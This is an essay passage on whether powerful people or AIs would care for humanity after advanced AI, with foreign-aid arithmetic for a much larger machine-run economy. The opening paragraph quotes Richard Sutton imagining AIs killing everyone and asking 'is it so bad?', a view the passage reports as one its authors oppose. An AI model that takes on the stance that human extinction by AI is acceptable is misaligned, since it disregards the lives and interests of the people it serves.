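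Some influential people in technology do not seem to mind whether humans survive. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error method now used to train many AIs, who imagined AIs killing everyone and asked, "is it so bad?" It also quotes a New York Times report that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares chose these examples to illustrate a view they oppose. The examples do not show how common that view is or how either man would treat the people around him.

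An elite is much more likely than an AI to care about individuals, since nobody has to build that care into humans. But members of an elite would probably care most about their families, friends and compatriots. An AI trained to respect everyone might be more impartial, if the training worked.

Foreign aid gives some idea of what rich people will do for strangers who have no power over them. In 2024 the governments of the main donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income, three times the share of world output that goes to wildlife. If machines made the world economy ten times larger and its owners gave away 0.33% of it, each of eight billion people would receive about $450 a year, less than half the World Bank's extreme poverty line. In an economy a hundred times larger, they would get about $4,500, a third of today's average output per person, though land and food might cost far more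 by then.

Aid is also easy to withdraw. In 2025 several governments, led by the United States, cut it sharply, and the people who relied on it for food and medicine had no vote in the decision.
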